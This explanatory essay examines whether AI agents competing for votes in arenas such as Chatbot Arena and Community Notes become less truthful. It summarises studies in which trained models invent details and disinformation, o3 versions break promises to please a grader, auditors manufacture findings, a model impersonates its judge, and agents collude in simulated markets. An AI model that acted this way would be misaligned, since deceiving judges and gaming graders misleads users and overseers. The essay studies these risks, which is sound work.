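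Judges often benefit when entrants adapt to them. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they were learning. Longer answers can help too. In the French data, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if voters mainly wanted complete answers.

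To test whether a change improves an entry or only wins votes, researchers can make two versions that differ only in that change and show both to two groups of judges. One group judges under the arena's normal conditions. The other has plenty of time, the relevant facts and help checking the sources, so its choices reflect quality more closely. This is a better test than looking at the developer's motives, since someone chasing votes may still improve the product.

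| Ordinary judges | Informed judges | What the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the new version | Prefer the new version | An improvement |
| Prefer the new version | See no difference | Gaming |
| Prefer the new version | Prefer the old version | Gaming that makes the entry worse |
| See no difference | Prefer the new version | An improvement that the arena fails to reward |

Adding a source to a Community Note could fall into any of the first three rows. If the source supports the correction, both groups should like it. If it is a reputable page that contains nothing about the claim, it will impress only raters who don't open it. If it replaces a less famous page that did contain the evidence, the note is worse.

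The test is limited because informed judges can also be swayed by good presentation and may disagree about what counts as better on contested subjects. It is also expensive, so an operator could run it on only a sample of changes. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for its simplest version, an experiment that varies an answer's formatting while keeping its content fixed. Until someone runs one, they recommend that arenas publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

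An easier check follows from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which real work tends to raise several features at once. A change is more likely to be a real improvement if it improves both an AI model's votes and its results on tests the developer was not targeting. The check works only if the developer enters the same model everywhere, which Meta did not do, according to LeCun.

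## Does competing for approval make AI agents more persuasive and less truthful?

Judges who can't check a claim have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Persuasiveness then adds error to the scores, as luck does, but this error persists when the vote is repeated. Suppose quality, persuasiveness and luck vary equally and independently among entries, and one entry scores 30 points above average. On average, each of the three contributes 10 of those points. In a new round of voting, the entry loses the 10 points from luck and still scores 20 above average. This seems to confirm its quality, although half of the remaining lead comes from persuasiveness. The entrant can then train its next version on the votes it won, which strengthens its persuasiveness as well as its quality.

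Experiments show fairly clearly that training models on an audience's choices makes them more persuasive. The evidence that it also makes them less truthful is weaker, and varies with the model, the task and the audience. True claims can persuade too, so truthfulness suffers only if invention or exaggeration wins more votes than the best honest entry, or is a side effect of something else that voters like.

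### Three simulated markets

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in sales, election and social media markets. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

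OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience of 20 people, each with a written persona. Each simulated person read two messages about the same item, wrote down their thoughts and chose one message.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, and the researchers train it on the one that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. This can teach it which parts of a message worked.

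GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. In a test on 100 messages, human annotators mostly agreed with its labels, though it missed four of the ten messages that they thought encouraged unsafe behaviour.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

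### Behind the percentages

The sales gains are smaller than they sound. They are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so a 6.3% gain means the trained model won about 56 contests in 100. The table shows truthfulness results for each market.

| Market | Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
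|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
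| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Only the social media figures in the summary come from a single model trained in a single way. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama after text feedback. In the election figures, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's and the 22.3% rise in disinformation is Qwen's, but combining them makes little difference because disinformation rose by 22% to 27% in all four cases.

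The percentage increases also look large because the baselines are small. The 188.6% rise in false posts is from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or about three more in every 100. That is still a serious change for a platform with millions of posts. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o labelled these pitches three times, and the whole increase comes from one run. In the other two, it flagged 2.54% of pitches for both the trained and untrained models.

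Falsehoods and wins did not always rise together. On social media, Llama won more contests after training and told fewer falsehoods. In sales, Qwen told more falsehoods but won hardly any more contests, which suggests that some of the increase in falsehoods came from the extra training itself, regardless of what the audience preferred. A good control would be a model trained on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones, but El and Zou compare their trained models with the untrained ones and with each other.

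Falsehoods also can't explain much of the increase in wins. Disinformation rose most in Qwen's social media posts after text feedback, by about three posts in 100. Even if each of those extra false posts had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would have added only about 1.6 wins per 100, and the model gained 7.5. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the false posts, the audience must mainly have been responding to something else.

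El and Zou's examples suggest what that was. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. One trained model called the case silicone, which the product description didn't say. The untrained model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had injured many people, and a trained one wrote that it had killed 80, when the article said at least 78. In both cases the trained model added a specific detail. If audiences like details, a model that learns to supply them will sometimes invent one. The falsehoods would then be a by-product of adding detail, and an entrant could reduce them by checking details against the source before submitting.

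El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience. They described its members to GPT-4o-mini by age, sex, education and similar facts instead of by biography. The trained models again won more contests, by similar or larger margins. The table shows the average rise in each kind of bad content across both models and both training methods.

| Content | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
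|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Populism is the most consistent effect, but a populist statement can be accurate. The rise in electoral disinformation, which had looked consistent, disappeared when the audience changed. So the same kind of training can affect truthfulness differently depending on who is judging, even when one language model plays all the judges.

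The experiment included one test with real people, using Llama's sales pitches after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that skill learned on simulated customers also works on real people. The test provides little evidence about whether people reward falsehood, because deception had barely increased in this case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

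### How the judge changes the contest

Describing a contest in agents' instructions can also change their behaviour, without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time answer the same question over several rounds while reading one another's proposals. In the competitive version, they told the models that there would be only one winner and that losers would "be removed from the platform".

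The researchers tested the agents on factual questions that take a lot of searching, open-ended research questions, and short essays defending a position. A language model scored the agents for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work, and attacks on rivals. The researchers combined these into an "over-competition" score, where higher is worse. For the open-ended tasks, they also had a model check each claim against web searches and rate its factuality from 0 to 1.

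| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: correct answers | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

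Competition did the most damage on tasks with no agreed answer. The factuality of the essays fell by almost half, and the agents drifted from the topic into arguing about particular points. The main changes in tone were more boasting, alarmist language and attacks. On factual questions, accuracy fell only slightly.

The fair judge was another language model. After each round, it gave advice and scored every proposal for qualities such as correctness and clarity. It reduced the bad behaviour on all three tasks and restored some of the lost factuality on the open-ended ones, but it cut accuracy on factual questions from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses needed for hard searches.

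They also tried a biased judge that praised some agents and criticised others by name, regardless of what the agents wrote. The agents responded with more flattery. Judges who vote for a familiar brand would create a similar incentive in an arena, which Arena's blind voting helps prevent.

The competitive instructions in this experiment combined a contest with a threat of removal, so Ma and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. In a real arena, a developer doesn't need to tell its model about either. The more important result is that agents under the same pressure behaved much better when someone openly scored them for correctness, which is feedback that a losing agent doesn't get from a vote alone.

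### What human audiences notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT about something else.

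Random members of the public moved opinions 4.7 points further than the neutral chat did. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points further, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3 points further after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI models averaged about 14 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect was then 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

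The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Quantity isn't the whole explanation, though, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI despite making only about five claims per conversation, by the paper's figures, compared with the AI's 12.

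People could barely tell who was misinforming them. This is the most important finding for arenas, because judges like these give agents no reason to check their facts. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

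A judge who can't enforce accuracy doesn't give an AI agent a reason to lie, either. In the experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Accuracy then depends on the developer's choices. That might be reassuring with one conscientious developer, but careless developers can also enter an open arena.

Each of these conversations had only one persuader, so there was no rival to point out mistakes, as there would be in a debate. They were also about policy, where it is easy to produce many plausible claims. Community Notes has a character limit that leaves little room for so many claims, and raters can open the cited source. Arena sets no comparable limit, and a visitor who asks an open-ended question may receive two long answers full of claims. Its correction for length removes some of the advantage of writing more, but two answers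 of the same length can contain very different numbers of claims.

The AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That is encouraging for politics, but it doesn't help an arena, where people usually vote within minutes of reading an entry.

### Learning to please the grader

The experiments so far measure what models write, and the same text can come from different habits. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, nobody can tell from the results which one the model has learned.

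*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of what a model believes its grader rewards from the effect of what it believes its developer prefers. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

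| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, without safety training, so they differ from the public model. The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also found that, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more on coding style as training went on, even though neither choice was better. In another experiment, they studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

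It is unclear how general this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. So training can produce reward-seeking, but perhaps only some kinds of training do.

The o3 result is partly encouraging for arenas, because the later version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, less often than the earlier version. An entrant trained to please raters should likewise become more accurate if the raters can recognise accuracy. Designers can also build the grader's preferences into an entrant directly, as X did with the Community Writer's approval filters.

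How judges give their verdicts can also affect what a model learns. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to find hidden behaviours in other models. When the researchers scored each investigation separately, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model were harder to exploit. This is a point in favour of head-to-head contests, since a judge may see through a dramatic claim more easily when comparing it with a sober account of the same case.

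Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, because with comparison alone the auditors would have raised too many false alarms. Community Notes has a rough equivalent, since raters can reject a note because the post didn't need one. Without that option, AI writers would have less reason to leave a post alone.

### From one model to many entrants

Selection works on a population of entrants in much the same way as on the behaviours of one model in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning. The training compares a model's attempts with one another and pushes the model towards the better ones. For each batch of attempts, the report gives the change in a behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, as:

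change in weight = learning constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × their average advantage in reward

A behaviour that earns high reward but almost never occurs spreads slowly at first because the training has few examples to strengthen, and a common behaviour that earns no extra reward doesn't spread. The report found that predictions were better when they used both how common a behaviour was beforehand and how much reward it earned than when they were based only on the model before this training.

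Now suppose that 1% of the entries in an arena embellish the facts, and that an embellished entry beats a plain one 56 times in 100. After each round of random pairings, every loser copies the entry that beat it. If p is the share of entries that embellish, then:

share after the next round = p + 0.12 × p × (1 − p)

The 0.12 is the difference between winning 56% and losing 44%. Embellishment reaches half of all entries after about 40 rounds and 99% after fewer than 40 more. If judges became slightly better at spotting it, so that embellished entries won only 48% of the time, the 0.12 would become −0.04 and embellishment would slowly die out. Judges can therefore miss some falsehoods without embellishment spreading, as long as embellished entries lose more often than they win.

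Real developers can't copy a rival this exactly, and they may care about their reputation outside the arena. But two features of an open arena make the problem harder than in a single model's training. Independent entrants start with different habits, so one of them is more likely to find a trick that a single model would never have tried. And a developer that stops its model from embellishing loses votes to rivals that don't. This is the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou fear, although their models never competed against a rival that was also learning.

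More diverse training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as *Physics of RL* argues from a toy mathematical model. By that reasoning, Arena would do more than Community Notes to encourage agents to guess what voters want, because Arena's visitors ask about almost everything and a trick that works on only one subject wins few votes. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it remains a hypothesis.

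Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for working out which pressures in training make a trait more common. Arena operators could try something similar with the votes they already have. They could have experts count the false claims in a sample of entries, then compare how often accurate and inaccurate entries of similar length and style win. The difference would indicate whether the arena is pushing its entrants toward accuracy or away from it.

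## When does competition between self-interested agents help the person judging them?

Competition helps a judge when one agent gains by exposing what another conceals. El and Zou found that models competing for an audience often became less truthful, but those models could not answer each other's claims. Long before AI agents existed, economists were studying rivals who can answer each other.

Suppose a used-car dealer has a ten-point inspection report and can leave points out but cannot forge them. A buyer who knows what a full report covers will assume the worst about anything missing, so the dealer might as well show her everything. A less experienced buyer won't notice that the page on the brakes is missing, but a rival dealer who has seen the report will gladly tell her.

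Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision-maker who is well informed and suspicious enough may not need competition at all. If she is neither, competition is not generally enough to protect her, but it can be if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. Their analysis assumes that she can verify what the parties tell her. Community Notes comes closer to meeting this assumption than Arena does, because raters can open a note's source.

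### Persuading without lying

An agent can also mislead by choosing how much to reveal. Economists model this as Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader commits in advance to a rule for what to report in each case. The listener knows the rule and draws sensible conclusions from each report.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a courtroom example. Suppose 200 of 300 defendants are guilty, and the judge acquits only if innocence is at least as likely as guilt. The defence lawyer knows the truth and wants acquittals. He tells the judge that all 100 innocent defendants and 100 of the guilty ones are innocent. Anyone he calls innocent is then equally likely to be innocent or guilty, so the judge acquits all 200. She gets 200 verdicts right, the same number as if she had convicted everyone without listening to him.

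Collina and colleagues prove that when two advocates with opposite aims respond to each other, the judge gets every verdict right in any equilibrium. If each advocate ignores the other, having two doesn't help the judge. A prosecutor who ignores the defence has no reason to report anything, because the judge would convict everyone by default. Once he takes the defence into account, he can raise convictions from 100 to 200 by revealing who is guilty.

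A single persuader may be just as useless when the stakes are lower. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) imagine an AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are unrelated to one another, the AI's best strategy leaves her no more accurate than she would be without the AI. If they are related, her score may rise, but by at most half.

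Adding persuaders usually helps the person judging them. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that more competition tends to reveal more information when persuaders can choose any kind of evidence, including evidence that depends on what their rivals present. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader wants the judge to choose its proposal, much like an entrant in an arena. Each reveals more about its proposal's quality as the number of rivals grows, and approaches full disclosure when there are very many rivals.

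People competing to persuade a listener reveal less than the theory predicts. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one persuader with two in a laboratory. Two persuaders together revealed more than one, and the listener earned more, but the two still did not reveal everything.

### How biased agents can add up to a good adviser

Collina and colleagues extend this work to conversations with AI models. A user has to choose an action, such as a treatment, without knowing which is best. Several agents know more than she does, and each has its own preferences about which action she chooses.

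Each developer first commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its model would reply at any point in any conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights is one such commitment. The user then learns the rules, consults the agents and acts. Everyone's payoff depends on her action, so an agent can gain or lose from her decision even if she never consulted it.

None of the agents has to share the user's goals. The condition is that some weighted mix of their goals comes close to hers:

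| w₁ × agent 1's value + … + wₖ × agent k's value + c − user's value | ≤ ε

This must hold for every action in every situation. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error in the approximation. The weights only have to exist, so the user doesn't need to know them.

Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, competition can serve her nearly as well as a perfectly aligned agent would. If she talks to every agent, this holds whenever a perfectly aligned agent could have led her to the best action. If such an agent could only have given her good estimates, she can still do well by stating her beliefs honestly and choosing better-looking actions more often, instead of always choosing the one that looks best. Small differences in what she learns then cause only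 small differences in what she does. If she tests every agent and then relies only on the best, the result holds without further assumptions about the information.

In the table, U* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned agent, and OPT is what she would get if she knew everything the agents know. There are n actions, and λ measures how strongly she favours better-looking ones.

| How she uses the agents | Further condition | Her value in any equilibrium |
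|---|---|---|
| Talks to all, then takes the best action | A perfectly aligned agent could lead her to the best action | At least U* − 2ε |
| Talks to all honestly, then favours better-looking actions | What she knows and what the agents know largely overlap | At least OPT − 2ε − estimation error − ln(n)/λ |
| Tests all, then uses only the best one | None | At least U* − 2ε |

An arena is closest to the case where the user tests all the agents and picks one. In equilibrium, she then gets at least U* − 2ε. To see why, suppose she were getting less. Any agent could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned agent would give, and she would pick that agent. No agent gains by switching in equilibrium, so each must do at least as well under the present outcome as under perfect advice. The present outcome must therefore score at least as high on the weighted mix of their goals. That mix is within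 ε of the user's own goals for each of the two outcomes, so she can be at most 2ε worse off than with perfect advice, which contradicts the assumption.

### Two drug companies and one doctor

The paper's main example is a doctor whose AI advisers are backed by rival drug companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug or minus 0.3 if she prescribes the rival's. The table describes a patient who would do best with no drug.

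| | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Value to agent A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value to agent B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two agents | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average if both also gain 0.2 from any drug | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The biases cancel, so the average of the agents matches the patient's benefit exactly and ε is zero. The doctor cannot tell what such patients need, but she can run a trial to see how they fare on each agent's advice.

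If agent A recommends drug A, agent B gets only 0.2. Agent B can persuade the doctor to switch by recommending drug B, which is better for patients and worth 0.9 to agent B. That leaves agent A with 0.3, so it recommends no drug, which is better still for patients and worth 0.7 to agent A. Agent B cannot beat that offer. Prescribing no drug is not either agent's first choice, but both prefer it to the rival's drug.

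Now suppose both agents gain a further 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. No weighting can cancel this bonus because both agents have it, and their average now favours drug B over no drug. The best choice of the constant c splits the error evenly, which makes ε 0.1. The guarantee falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which even drug A would meet.

That is only the worst case, and these two agents would still recommend no drug. Agent A now values drug B at 0.5 and no drug at 0.7, so it would still rather persuade the doctor to prescribe nothing than see drug B prescribed. But if one company owned both drugs, the 0.3 terms would disappear. Both agents would value drug B at 0.8 and no drug at 0.7, so neither would have a reason to suggest no drug, and the patient would get 0.6. A shared bias is therefore most dangerous when the agents' interests otherwise conflict little.

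### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a user's values better than any single model. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to score 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those scores as the user's values. They then created 100 "agents" by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mix had 52% less squared error than the best single agent. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71%. An unweighted average of the agents did poorly.

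These agents were all one model with different instructions, and their disagreements may not resemble those between companies. A more realistic test compared individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys with those of nine language models. Weighted mixes of the models' answers again came closer to people's answers than the best single model did.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small invented markets, and one based on film ratings, with up to six agents. The user never did worse than the guarantee and usually did better. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second agent. These calculations check the mathematics, but no AI model chose a strategy in them. No known method can always find an equilibrium efficiently in games like these, so real developers might never reach one.

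### Biases that models share

One hopeful argument for the condition is that developers all aim at the user's goals and miss in different directions. If the misses are independent, enough agents will average out. Collina and colleagues calculate that a simple average is within ε everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of agents exceeds:

ln(2 × actions × situations / δ) / (2ε²)

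With ten actions, ten situations, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to 415 agents. Fewer may be enough with well-chosen weights, but Community Notes had only 19 active AI writers in June 2026.

Models also tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

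If the errors of every pair of models have correlation r, averaging k models multiplies the typical error by √(r + (1 − r)/k). When r is 0.77, averaging three models reduces the error by 8%, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it by only 12%. When r is 0.2, the reductions are 32% and 55%.

These studies measured factual mistakes, but companies' goals may differ from one another more than their models' knowledge does. Each developer would like its own products recommended, and such biases tend to cancel out. But every developer in an arena also gains from answers that flatter the judge or look thorough, and adding entrants doesn't cancel that shared incentive.

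### Judges who cannot measure their own benefit

The guarantee for testing all the agents also assumes that the user can tell which one helps her most. Suppose the doctor judges the agents by how satisfied patients are as they leave, and patients like to leave with a prescription. Agent A can no longer win by recommending no drug. The proof fails for the same reason, because an agent that switches to perfect advice may not be picked.

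Arena's voters are often in this position. They may never learn whether the advice worked, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest they may not notice when it is false. A programmer who runs both pieces of code before voting is much closer to the user in the theorem.

### Agents that change after winning

Once the hospital has signed a contract with agent A, the agent's company would get a value of 0.8 instead of 0.7 by going back to recommending drug A. The theorem excludes this by assuming the conversation rules are fixed. Collina and colleagues think that assumption suits models with static weights, but acknowledge that it may fail as agents keep more memory and change over time.

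Arena requires the released model to be identical to the tested one, which protects against swapping in a different model after the test. This rule gives less protection against an agent that behaves differently once it recognises that the test is over. Community Notes has less of this problem because raters judge each note, so a writer has to win approval again with every new note.

### One answer for everyone

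This model uses a single user to represent all users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when there are several users.

Suppose two providers know a fact that would help two users. The first provider gains 1 if Ann learns it and 2 if Ben does not, while the second gains 1 if Ben learns it and 2 if Ann does not. If they can speak privately, the first tells Ann and the second tells Ben. If each must give everyone the same answer, a provider gains 1 by sharing the fact and 2 by staying silent, so both stay silent and neither user learns it.

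A Community Note is the same text for every reader, so a writer with political aims could face this choice. The guarantee holds again if each provider's goals are a positive mix of the users' interests and the provider can reveal everything it knows. This condition is stronger, and the models fitted it less well in the paper's tests on opinion surveys.

### Debate as competition with a right of reply

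In the contests so far, an agent wins by making a better offer, but in debate it wins by showing what is wrong with the other side's case. Two equally capable AIs argue over an answer, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one AI gives a false total for an invoice with 1,024 lines. Its opponent asks for the total of each half, and at least one of those must be false or they will not add up to the total it gave. The opponent picks a half with a false total and asks again. After ten rounds they are arguing about one line, which the judge can check herself.

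*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, debates of reasonable length can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. That result assumes ideal debaters. A real debater might build a long argument whose flaw nobody can find in time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees against this, but only for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors along the way do not change the answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted impression of everything else.

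In the first experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing parts of them. But in 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make human judges more accurate. Debate worked better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. A large 2024 study of AI judges had mixed results when the debaters had no such hidden information.

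*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and, for comparison, an adviser with no opponent.

| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
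|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement among people is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with one adviser and finished only nine points higher, so the 16-point rise may overstate the benefit.

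A critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks what it claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges assess answers to programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Rebuttals had no measurable effect, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

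Rebuttals may matter more when the agents are learning to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up as training continued. (Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.)

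The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the other side reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two answers side by side, with no critic. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw one answer at a time. Rosu and Wang found the opposite with their AI auditors, so the effect probably depends on the task. On Arena, neither model can challenge the other's answer, so a voter can miss an error that the rival model might have pointed out.

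## Can competing agents collude?

Competition between agents helps the human judge only while the agents are trying to win. Two agents may stop trying if both would gain from an easier contest. AI agents in simulated markets have colluded in this way many times, sometimes by written agreement and sometimes without exchanging messages. Most of the evidence comes from markets, where researchers can measure collusion by its effect on prices. There appears to be no documented case of AI agents colluding in contests for human approval.

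### How advertisers bid for a place on the page

Search engines auction the advertising slots on their results pages. Under the "generalized second-price" rule, which Google adopted in 2002, each advertiser names the most it will pay for a click, the highest bidder gets the top slot, and each winner pays the bid of the advertiser just below it. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, give an example with two slots and three advertisers who each bid what a click is worth to them.

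| Advertiser | Bid | Clicks per hour | Price per click | Payment per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 200 | $4 | $800 |
| Second | $4 | 100 | $2 | $200 |
| Third | $2 | None | None | None |

Google also multiplies each bid by a quality score, which depends partly on how often people click the ad. Suppose a bakery bids $3 with a score of 0.10, and a supermarket chain bids $5 with a score of 0.04. The products are 0.30 and 0.20, so the bakery ranks first despite bidding less. It pays $2, the lowest bid that would still match the chain (0.20 / 0.10).

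Under the older rule, each winner paid its own bid, and a single fast bidding program could hold prices down without any agreement between advertisers. Suppose the first advertiser in the table has a program that reacts instantly, while the others can change their bids once a day. The second advertiser gains nothing by bidding more than $2.01, because the program will outbid it anyway. The search engine then earns at most $2.02 a click, even though both leading advertisers value clicks at far more.

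### Rivals who share an agency

Many advertisers leave the bidding to a marketing agency, and two rivals may hire the same one. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) analyse this case in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*.

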